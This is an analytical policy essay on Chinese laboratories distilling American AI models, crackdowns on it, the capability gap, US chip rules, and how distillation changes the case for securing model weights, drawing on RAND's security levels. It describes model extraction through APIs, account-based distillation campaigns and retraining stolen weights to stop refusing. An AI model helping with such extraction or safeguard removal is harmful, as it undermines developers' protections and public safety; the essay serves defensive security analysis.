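Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether the distillers it turned away went to another company, and several reports suggest that many did. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* described Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, as a growing group of customers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. Anthropic was tightening its defences at the time, while Astra's original safeguards let through more than half of one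 kind of attack in a test OpenAI ran later.

After OpenAI tightened its own defences, Chinese developers' interest shifted again. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cited a person familiar with Moonshot as saying the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become increasingly hard to get. On 3 December, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* extended the claim to many Chinese companies, again citing unnamed people.

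The models reportedly being distilled are Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google made more widely available on 10 November, and Gemini 4 Neon, which it began releasing on 18 November. Google DeepMind noticed unusual demand and is disabling suspicious accounts, according to unwire.hk's *傳中國 AI 企業轉向蒸餾 Gemini 4 Google 據報停用可疑帳戶* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *美媒：中国企业转向蒸馏Gemini模型 谷歌将加强防堵* adds that the pattern of demand closely matched distillation by Chinese companies and that Google is preparing further countermeasures. Nobody has independently confirmed which companies took part or how many accounts Google has disabled.

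The timing is consistent with the restrictions having pushed distillers to other models, but distillers also move to new models whether or not they have lost access to older ones, as MiniMax did when Anthropic released a new Claude. Reuters' source gave both reasons, saying that the latest releases from Google and Meta had also made their models attractive to distill. If new models were the whole explanation, the laboratories would have added Gemini and kept using Claude. Traffic counts from Anthropic and Google for the same weeks would show whether they did.

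One company's restrictions can have much less overall effect if distillers switch to another company's model. For example, if distillers had taken 100 units of reasoning from Claude each month, and now took 5 from Claude and 50 from Gemini, Anthropic's figure of a 95% reduction would be correct, but the distillers would have lost only 45% of their total.

Chinese developers would have lost more than that if Gemini is a poorer teacher. Developers who had tried it told The Information that the gains so far were limited, according to unwire.hk. Neon had been out for barely two weeks, so they may simply not have finished training. But Lambert has reported that some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and a laboratory that has built its training around Claude's answers can't necessarily switch to Gemini's. Distillers also have few alternatives left. If Google and Meta adopt defences as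 strict as Anthropic's, distillers will have to rely on older or weaker American models.

### Delays reported in China

The most specific report of a slowdown concerns Z.AI (Zhipu). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but it had not done so when Reuters reported late that month. Only one of these unnamed sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

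That person has some credibility because the admission could hurt Z.AI. It implies that the company was relying on models it had no permission to copy, at a time when US officials were talking about sanctions. But an employee whose project is late may prefer to blame Anthropic. The size of GLM-5.5 may also help explain the delay, since it has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the 750-billion-weight model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in the meantime and claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights. If independent tests confirm this, the delay has set the company back less than it would otherwise appear.

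Safeguards have slowed Moonshot too, according to the source who described its turn to Google and Meta, but Reuters does not estimate by how much.

One source told The Information that DeepSeek internally estimates it is three to six months behind the best American models, and would be nine months behind if US companies blocked distillation completely. Summaries of The Information's report don't explain how DeepSeek made the estimate, and the block is incomplete because Gemini remains usable.

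The estimate also does not show whether the gap would stay at nine months. A laboratory that loses one batch of training data falls behind once and can then keep pace, but one that needs answers from American models to train each new model may fall further behind with every release. This distinction matters more for US policy than whether the gap is six or nine months, and nothing published so far can settle which case applies.

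### Kimi K3 and the value of distillation

How much the safeguards can slow a laboratory depends on how much it was gaining from distillation. The most prominent dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. That month Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of building it by covertly distilling Claude Fable. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

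On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which reports the models' abilities and safety tests. K3 came out about three to seven weeks later. That was too soon for Fable's answers to have shaped K3's pre-training, which takes months for a model of this kind, but they could have played a part in post-training, since by Anthropic's count DeepSeek collected millions of exchanges within two weeks that summer.

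Moonshot's release schedule makes it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's ability. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Because K3 kept to this six-month schedule, Moonshot had presumably settled its design and done most of the training before anyone outside Anthropic could use Fable. Older Claude models could still have contributed. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but some predate Fable's release and others came from Moonshot's own customers, so the total doesn't indicate how much Fable contributed to K3.

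Moonshot's denial does not rule out distillation, because the company could truthfully credit its architecture for K3's performance even if it had also trained the model on some of Claude's answers. Reuters' source also implied that Moonshot had been using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, saying that it turned to Google's and Meta's when data from the first two became scarce. Most plausibly, Moonshot built a strong model of its own and used American models' answers to improve particular skills. No published evidence supports the stronger American claim that K3 owes its performance to Fable.

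Analysts also disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers in general. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, as saying that "theft via distillation" is part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Anthropic says that the advances of the laboratories it accused depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Lambert, in Interconnects, calls the benefits "very jagged". He writes that a laboratory with no training method of its own for some skill can improve massively by copying the leading model, but that most distillation is the rather benign use of a model to clean and refine data the laboratory already has.

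Lambert returned to the subject in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, citing Nvidia's Nemotron models, which Nvidia largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Nobody takes this as proof that Nvidia can't train models. This is a fair point about what distillation shows about a company's ability, but it doesn't address the scale of the Chinese campaigns or the stolen cards.

Alperovitch and Lambert agree more than their tone suggests. Alperovitch claims only that distillation is part of the explanation, and Lambert accepts that it can help developers catch up faster, but they differ on how large a part it plays. SCSP warns that convergence in scores "does not establish causation", because benchmark results don't show how much of a laboratory's progress is its own and how much comes from distillation.

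Distillation may be worth more now than it was when DeepSeek built R1. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, adds that China's industry for producing specialised post-training data is at a very early stage. Chinese laboratories can therefore use American models' answers in place of data they can't easily buy at home. But much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, which depends more on chips than on another model's answers.

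### The size of the gap

A slowdown should eventually appear in the capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The longest series comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Measured in index points, SCSP reads the gap on Epoch's chart as about 26 in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

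These points can be turned into months with a rough calculation. The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 in June 2026, which is

$$\frac{163 - 142}{17} \approx 1.2 \text{ points a month}.$$

At that rate, the best American model passed K3's score about four months before Fable 5 came out, so K3 trailed by about five months when Moonshot released it in July. That gap fits the other estimates reasonably well. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* collects several of these estimates, including one by Firefox maker Mozilla, and scores from Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on its own index.

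| Date | Comparison | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and the best US model, Epoch index | About 3 points | SCSP |
| November 2025 | Best Chinese and US models, Epoch index | About 9 points | SCSP |
| Summer 2026 | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, Epoch index | 5 points | SCSP |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier, Mozilla | 3 to 6 months | Tom's Hardware |
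| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, Epoch | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek's internal estimate | 3 to 6 months | SBS News |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) and Claude Fable 5.2 (65), Artificial Analysis index | 18 points | Tom's Hardware |

The gap depends a good deal on who released a model last. It narrows when a Chinese laboratory releases a new flagship and widens when an American one does. The gap's rise from 3 points to 9 during 2025 coincided with the first restrictions, but it shrank again by the summer of 2026 with the same restrictions in force. By Anthropic's count, distillation peaked while the gap was shrinking, which is consistent with the view that copying helps Chinese laboratories catch up. Two movements in one index are too few to tell whether copying or the usual timing of releases explains the change.

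The 18-point gap in November is measured on a different scale, and it can't be compared with older editions of the index because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. The new version gives more weight to tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware also points to a jump in ability among the American laboratories, which could widen the gap even if Chinese developers had not slowed down.

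The new safeguards would take time to affect these scores. Anthropic says Z.AI was distilling Claude while it developed GLM-5.3, which Epoch still put six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The first models that Chinese companies train largely without Claude's reasoning will probably appear in 2027.

### The chip rule of November 2026

By then Chinese laboratories will also have lost much of their access to American chips. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100 chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States provides a Chinese company with computing equivalent to roughly 750 H100s or more. Operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.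 Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with exceptions for some American companies.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on, mostly abroad. It has scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information, and is looking for capacity in Europe. MiniMax and Alibaba have both said that they will rely more on Chinese chips, but SBS News notes that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can't make enough of them because it can't buy the best equipment.

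News reports have tended to combine the effects of limits on chips and the crackdown on distillation. Tom's Hardware's headline attributes a possible nine-month gap to export controls, domestic chips and the distillation crackdown, but DeepSeek's estimate concerned distillation alone. The researcher who told The Information "we're finished" was describing an industry under both pressures. Moonshot's internal forecast is about chips. The company expects the usual six months between major releases to grow to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which could delay Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027.

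The chip rule is very unlikely to have caused Z.AI to miss its November target for GLM-5.5. The company missed it within days of the rule taking effect, when existing data centres still had most of their 90 days left. Fear of the rule may have disrupted some contracts, but the safeguards and the size of the model are better explanations. The rule may explain any further delay from the end of the year into 2027, which Reuters' source blamed on it.

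The two causes also interact, because a laboratory that loses either chips or answers from American models needs the other more. Anthropic argued in February that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, which would mean that the chip rule also reduces distillation. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory that distils but trains on Chinese chips finishes its next model three months late, and one that rents foreign chips but doesn't distil finishes four months late. If a third laboratory trains on Chinese chips, doesn't distil and finishes nine months late, two of those months come from the combination and can't be credited to either measure alone.

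This kind of comparison requires laboratories that differ in their exposure. A few differ in their exposure to chip restrictions, as DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips while Moonshot has relied on foreign ones. It would be harder to find a leading Chinese laboratory that does not distil American models, and with so few companies, a single failed training run could distort the results.

Scores for individual skills would help more. If the safeguards are responsible, Chinese models should fall behind mainly in the skills distillers targeted, such as agent work, coding and cybersecurity. A chip shortage should hold them back more evenly across skills, since it limits both the size of the base model and the amount of reinforcement learning. The two patterns will probably overlap somewhat, because agent skills also need a lot of reinforcement learning.

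The American companies hold the rest of the evidence. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published monthly counts of extracted reasoning tokens, using the same definition, outsiders could see how much distillation had stopped and how much had moved from one company's models to another's. An auditor could also run test accounts that imitate distillers and record how many each company caught. If a company caught 80 of 100 test accounts, its count of real distillers' accounts would need to rise by about a quarter to include those it missed.

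Counts would still not measure how much each answer helps. To measure that, researchers could post-train a strong open-weight base model twice with the same amount of computing, once with answers from an American model whose developer had agreed to the experiment and once without them. If the two versions scored about the same, safeguards against distillation could not be slowing Chinese laboratories by much, however many tokens they blocked.

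## What distillation means for the case for protecting weights

A Chinese laboratory that can no longer get useful answers from American models could try to obtain their weights instead. OpenAI has long presented its API as a way to prevent this. In October 2023 it wrote that it gave outsiders access through the API "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. But distillation can copy some of a model's ability through the API without access to the weights. This could make protecting weights less worthwhile, or it could make it more important as companies restrict distillation, which is easier than obtaining the weights.

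### What each route yields

Unlike a distiller, a thief who has a model's weights needs no training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only two requirements for using stolen weights: the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the way its parts fit together. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Running one copy is fairly cheap. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nvidia's H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them can hold the model with some room for working data. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts, a year's rent comes to

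$$16 \times 8{,}760 \times \$2 \approx \$280{,}000,$$

about a twentieth of what DeepSeek quoted for training the smaller V3. Sixteen chips are also far below the 750 or so at which the US chip rule of November 2026 starts to apply. One copy could serve a research team or a military unit. Serving millions of customers would take many thousands of chips, and Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post on attackers' motives, doubts that a state like Russia could undercut OpenAI with OpenAI's own model.

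A laboratory that stole the weights would also have the best possible teacher for distillation, because it could record every reasoning trace and the probability of every word. Account bans, encrypted reasoning and watermarks would not prevent this, because they work only while the developer is running the model.

A distiller sees only the model's outputs, and the model itself remains what LawAI, a legal research institute, calls a black box. If Claude refuses to help with a cyberattack, the distiller gets only the refusal, but someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

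| | Copied answers | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ability gained | Part of the model's skill, mainly in the areas queried | All of it |
| Computing power needed | Enough to train a student and run it | Enough to run the model |
| Unreleased models | Out of reach, unless someone leaks access | Within reach |
| Subjects the model refuses | Mostly refusals | Whatever the model knows, after some retraining |
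| Developer's remedy afterwards | Closing the accounts, though the copier keeps the answers | Almost none |

RAND also lists a technique between the two, model extraction, in which an attacker works out some of a model's actual weights from its answers. Researchers with ordinary API access have used it to recover the embedding matrix, a table of numbers that represents each token inside the model, from several OpenAI models. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could extract much more, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

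### RAND's attackers and security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the data centre, and had the experts estimate how feasible each one was for five categories of attacker. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one category.

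| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
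| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND's most urgent recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people who can reach them and harden the software through which staff use them. It also recommends guarding against insiders, building several layers of defence, hiring outside teams to imitate real attackers and using confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of the chip so that other software on the machine can't read it. RAND thought developers could complete most of this within about a year, but that SL5 was "currently not possible". It warned that the measures needed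 against the most capable states might take five years to develop.

Later work has concentrated on that top level. Nevo, who led the 2024 report, calls for a national programme to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. RAND has also extended its method to the knowledge of how to train a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes five more security levels for such knowledge, which is harder to protect than weights because an engineer can easily remember a training trick but can't memorise a terabyte of data.

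Companies don't publish their security levels, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, places most of them between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If either estimate is right, the companies' weights are not yet protected against the state agencies most likely to want them.

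### Three views of what distillation changes

Banerjee gives a reason to worry less about protecting weights. If open-weight models are only "a couple months" behind the best closed ones, stolen weights "aren't that valuable on the margin", because a buyer could download something nearly as good for free. Banerjee raised this as one doubt about the price stolen weights might fetch, in a post that Banerjee says took about an hour. Distillation strengthens the argument because copied answers help keep open models close to the closed ones. RAND accepts the underlying principle that the right level of security depends partly on whether people can already get comparable abilities elsewhere, and says that nobody gains from guarding copies of a model that is already public.

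RAND and Nevo argue that weights deserve far more protection than they get. RAND writes that a thief would have "direct access to the crown jewels" and a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A competitor's open model doesn't remove that danger if the stolen model is stronger.

Another argument is that a developer needs to guard against both weight theft and distillation. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes and holds that extra spending against one category of attack can't make up for gaps in another, since each may be an independent path to the same model. Anthropic makes a similar argument about export controls, saying that distillation lets Chinese laboratories close the lead that chip limits are supposed to preserve. The argument for both protections is compatible with RAND's view of weights, and RAND holds both. Banerjee and RAND differ over how much the weights add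 to what a rival can already get, which depends on how well distillation is working.

### A simple model of the reward for theft

A rival that steals the best released American model catches up to it at once, so the theft gains the rival as many months as it was behind. DeepSeek reportedly estimated internally, in a figure Tom's Hardware also cites, that this gap is three to six months while distillation works and would be nine if American companies blocked it completely. A complete block would therefore multiply the months gained by stealing a released model by one and a half to three.

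The estimates that 80,000 Hours cites lead to a similar result. By those estimates, Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, and distillation has closed roughly half of the thirteen-month gap that researchers would expect from China's computing power alone. If so, ending distillation would double the reward.

A developer that blocks distillation without improving its weight security becomes a better target for theft, because stealing the weights then gains a thief more time. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and success gains the thief $G$ months, the expected gain is $pG$ months. To keep that unchanged when $G$ rises from six to nine, the developer has to cut $p$ by a third. If $G$ rises from three to nine, it has to cut $p$ by two thirds.

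This doesn't make blocking distillation a mistake. The developer cares about the lead it keeps, which is on average $(1-p)G$ months. The following table uses invented probabilities of successful theft, 50% with weak weight security and 10% with strong security.

| | Distillation works ($G = 6$) | Distillation blocked ($G = 9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak weight security ($p = 50\%$) | 3.0 months | 4.5 months |
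| Strong weight security ($p = 10\%$) | 5.4 months | 8.1 months |

Blocking distillation alone adds 1.5 months to the lead, and strengthening weight security alone adds 2.4 months. Doing both adds 5.1 months, more than the sum of the two. Each protection adds more when the other is in place, which supports the view that developers need both.

In the table, $p$ is the same whether or not the developer blocks distillation, but a larger reward for theft might lead attackers to try harder. With weak weight security, blocking would leave the developer worse off if it raised the chance of theft from a half to more than two thirds. With strong security, it would have to raise the chance from 10% to more than 40%.

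How much harder attackers would try probably depends on who they are. RAND notes that a state with large hacking programmes has already paid for most of its tools, so one more operation costs it little. Such a state would probably want the weights even for a gain of three months, and a gain of nine months would hardly change its plans. A bigger reward is more likely to sway criminal groups and industrial spies, the attackers RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

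Counting the gain in months also understates how quickly the reward for theft grows with the gap, because a larger lead lasts longer. If the rival improves at the same pace as the Americans, a stolen model starts $G$ months ahead of the rival's own, and that lead shrinks by one month each month. The total advantage is $G^2/2$, which is 18 for a six-month gap and 40.5 for a nine-month gap. If blocking distillation widened the gap from six months to nine, it would therefore more than double the reward, although the gap would grow by only half. A rival that used the stolen model as a teacher could keep some of the advantage for longer.

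The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* raises a different worry. Building the most powerful AI first is worth less if anyone can steal the winner's model, so better security may give companies and governments more reason to race. The post calls this plausible but doesn't claim that it outweighs the benefits of security. Blocking distillation should have the same effect, since it also makes a lead last longer. But a longer lead also gives the leader more room to slow down for safety, and the fear that China will catch up is a standard American argument against slowing down. Which effect is stronger depends on whom the leader is worried about, since a secure lead over China does nothing to ease a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

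### Models that no customer can use

Developers finish training their models some time before they release them. If a developer's best internal model is $u$ months ahead of its best public one, a thief who takes the internal model gains

$$G + u.$$

If $u$ is four months, then on DeepSeek's estimate, stealing the weights would gain a thief seven to ten months while distillation works and thirteen once it is blocked. Access controls would raise the reward for theft by 30% to 86%, compared with 50% to 200% for a released model. Theft gains more time than it would for a released model, but a smaller share of the gain depends on blocking distillation.

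This weakens the argument that open rivals make weights less worth guarding. Even if a Chinese laboratory matched every American model on sale, making $G$ zero, it could still gain four months by stealing an internal one. Banerjee agrees that there is "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research. He imagines a model that makes research five times as fast. While only the developer has the model, the developer makes five months of ordinary progress each month and a rival makes one, so the rival falls four months further behind each month, or 24 months in half a year. Stealing the model on the first day could in principle prevent that.

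A Chinese thief's supply of chips would limit how much of this it could use. One copy of the model needs about sixteen chips, but speeding up a laboratory's research would take thousands of copies, plus computing power for their experiments. The United States has roughly sixteen times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

Banerjee also suggests that a state may get only one good chance to steal weights, because developers would tighten security after a theft. A state that believes this would do better to wait for an internal model with a large lead than to steal one already on sale. If a developer withholds a model from the public for safety reasons, $u$ grows, and so does the incentive to steal it.

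Internal models should be easier to protect, however. RAND's SL5 would keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, which isn't practical for a model that millions of people use over the internet. A model that only a few researchers use doesn't need that connection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal models, and this seems the best use of a limited security budget, since the developer has the most to lose if these models are stolen. The main drawback is that the developer's own staff would have to do without the model for much of their everyday work.

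Limited releases are harder to classify. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor on the day Anthropic launched a limited-release programme. The article doesn't say the group took any weights. The case shows how a distiller could get answers from a model that isn't generally available, so developers need identity checks and monitoring even when they have only a few approved customers.

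### Why limits on outgoing data miss copied answers

RAND suggests using the size of the weights against a thief, by physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Copied answers are smaller, though not always by much. Three English words make about four tokens, so a token takes up roughly four bytes as plain text. The 32 billion tokens assumed earlier for the three campaigns of February 2026 would come to

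$$32 \times 10^{9} \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 130 \text{ gigabytes},$$

about an eighth of a trillion-weight model. The roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would make about 1.5 terabytes at the same length, more than the model itself.

Limits on outgoing data work because a server that runs a model sends out very little. Suppose that one writes 10,000 tokens a second for all its customers together, or 40 kilobytes a second, and that the developer installs hardware that lets through no more than twice that. A thief who has taken over the server and uses all the spare capacity can remove 40 kilobytes of weights a second. Copying a terabyte would take

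$$\frac{10^{12}}{40{,}000} = 25 \text{ million seconds},$$

or about 290 days, during which the developer has time to notice. A thief who controlled many servers would need less time, so the developer has to watch them as a group.

The same limit does not stop distillation, because the data leaves as answers to paying customers, which the limit has to let through. Spread over three months, 130 gigabytes of answers is about 17 kilobytes a second, less than half of what this one server normally sends to its customers. Across 24,000 accounts, that averages a little over five megabytes each, about the size of a photograph.

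The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 and traced largely to people linked to Moonshot had even less traffic per user. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that it reached 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users over 24 and 25 July 2026, an average of fewer than four requests per user. OpenAI also found a related network of over 15,000 users, which it says it had shut down by 28 July. A limit on data would not have caught any of these users.

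RAND's experts argued heatedly about using these limits even to protect weights. Some thought them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate customers, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to the service. The calculation above supports the first group if the model outputs only text. A model that also produces video has to send out far more data, so a thief could take out much more as well.

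Limits on a network also don't stop people from carrying data out of the building. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on rented servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each packed fifteen hard drives in a suitcase, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. A terabyte of weights fits on a single drive. RAND's SL4 therefore forbids bringing devices near the systems that store weights, and SL5 adds supervision for everyone who enters.

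### Models released without their safeguards

American companies also defend both protections on public safety grounds. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can let malicious actors copy a model's core abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". Anthropic says the risk multiplies if the copier then releases the student model's weights, because the abilities spread beyond any single government's control. RAND makes a similar argument about theft, saying that anyone who has a model's weights faces few obstacles to misusing it.

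Distillation affects a developer's two kinds of safeguard differently. The first kind is in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A student model can learn to refuse from its teacher, as the imitators of ChatGPT did in 2023, although the student's developer can leave refusals out of the training data. The second kind is outside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and staff who ban accounts. These aren't in the model's answers or weights, so neither a distiller nor a thief obtains them.

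One objection is that the argument applies equally to models trained without distillation. OpenAI has itself released open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b. The danger comes from publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model, however its developer trained it. Distillation adds to the danger by making such a model available sooner.

The extra time the restrictions provide may be the best measure of their safety benefit. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. On DeepSeek's estimate, a complete block would delay the arrival of a dangerous ability in Chinese open models by another three to six months. That delay could be useful if software companies used it to fix the flaws that a strong hacking model would find, but would help very little otherwise.

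Critics also suspect that companies warning about open models have a commercial motive, since those models take business from them. Fedasiuk cites the investor Bill Gurley, who argued in the *Washington Post* that treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained goes against free-market principles. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a particular model is dangerous. Distillers have sought skills ranging from legal writing to cybersecurity, and a student model that drafts better contracts doesn't threaten public safety. The companies' case would be stronger if they published tests showing which dangerous skills pass from teacher to student.

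Theft and distillation also differ in who would end up with the model. Chinese laboratories routinely publish their weights, so a distilled model may well reach everyone. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because the theft would harm its diplomatic relations if it were discovered. A developer that had trained its model to respond to a secret phrase could try the phrase on suspicious new models, but only on those it could access. A government that kept the weights to itself could remove the model's refusals and use it for years without outsiders being able to check whether it was stolen.
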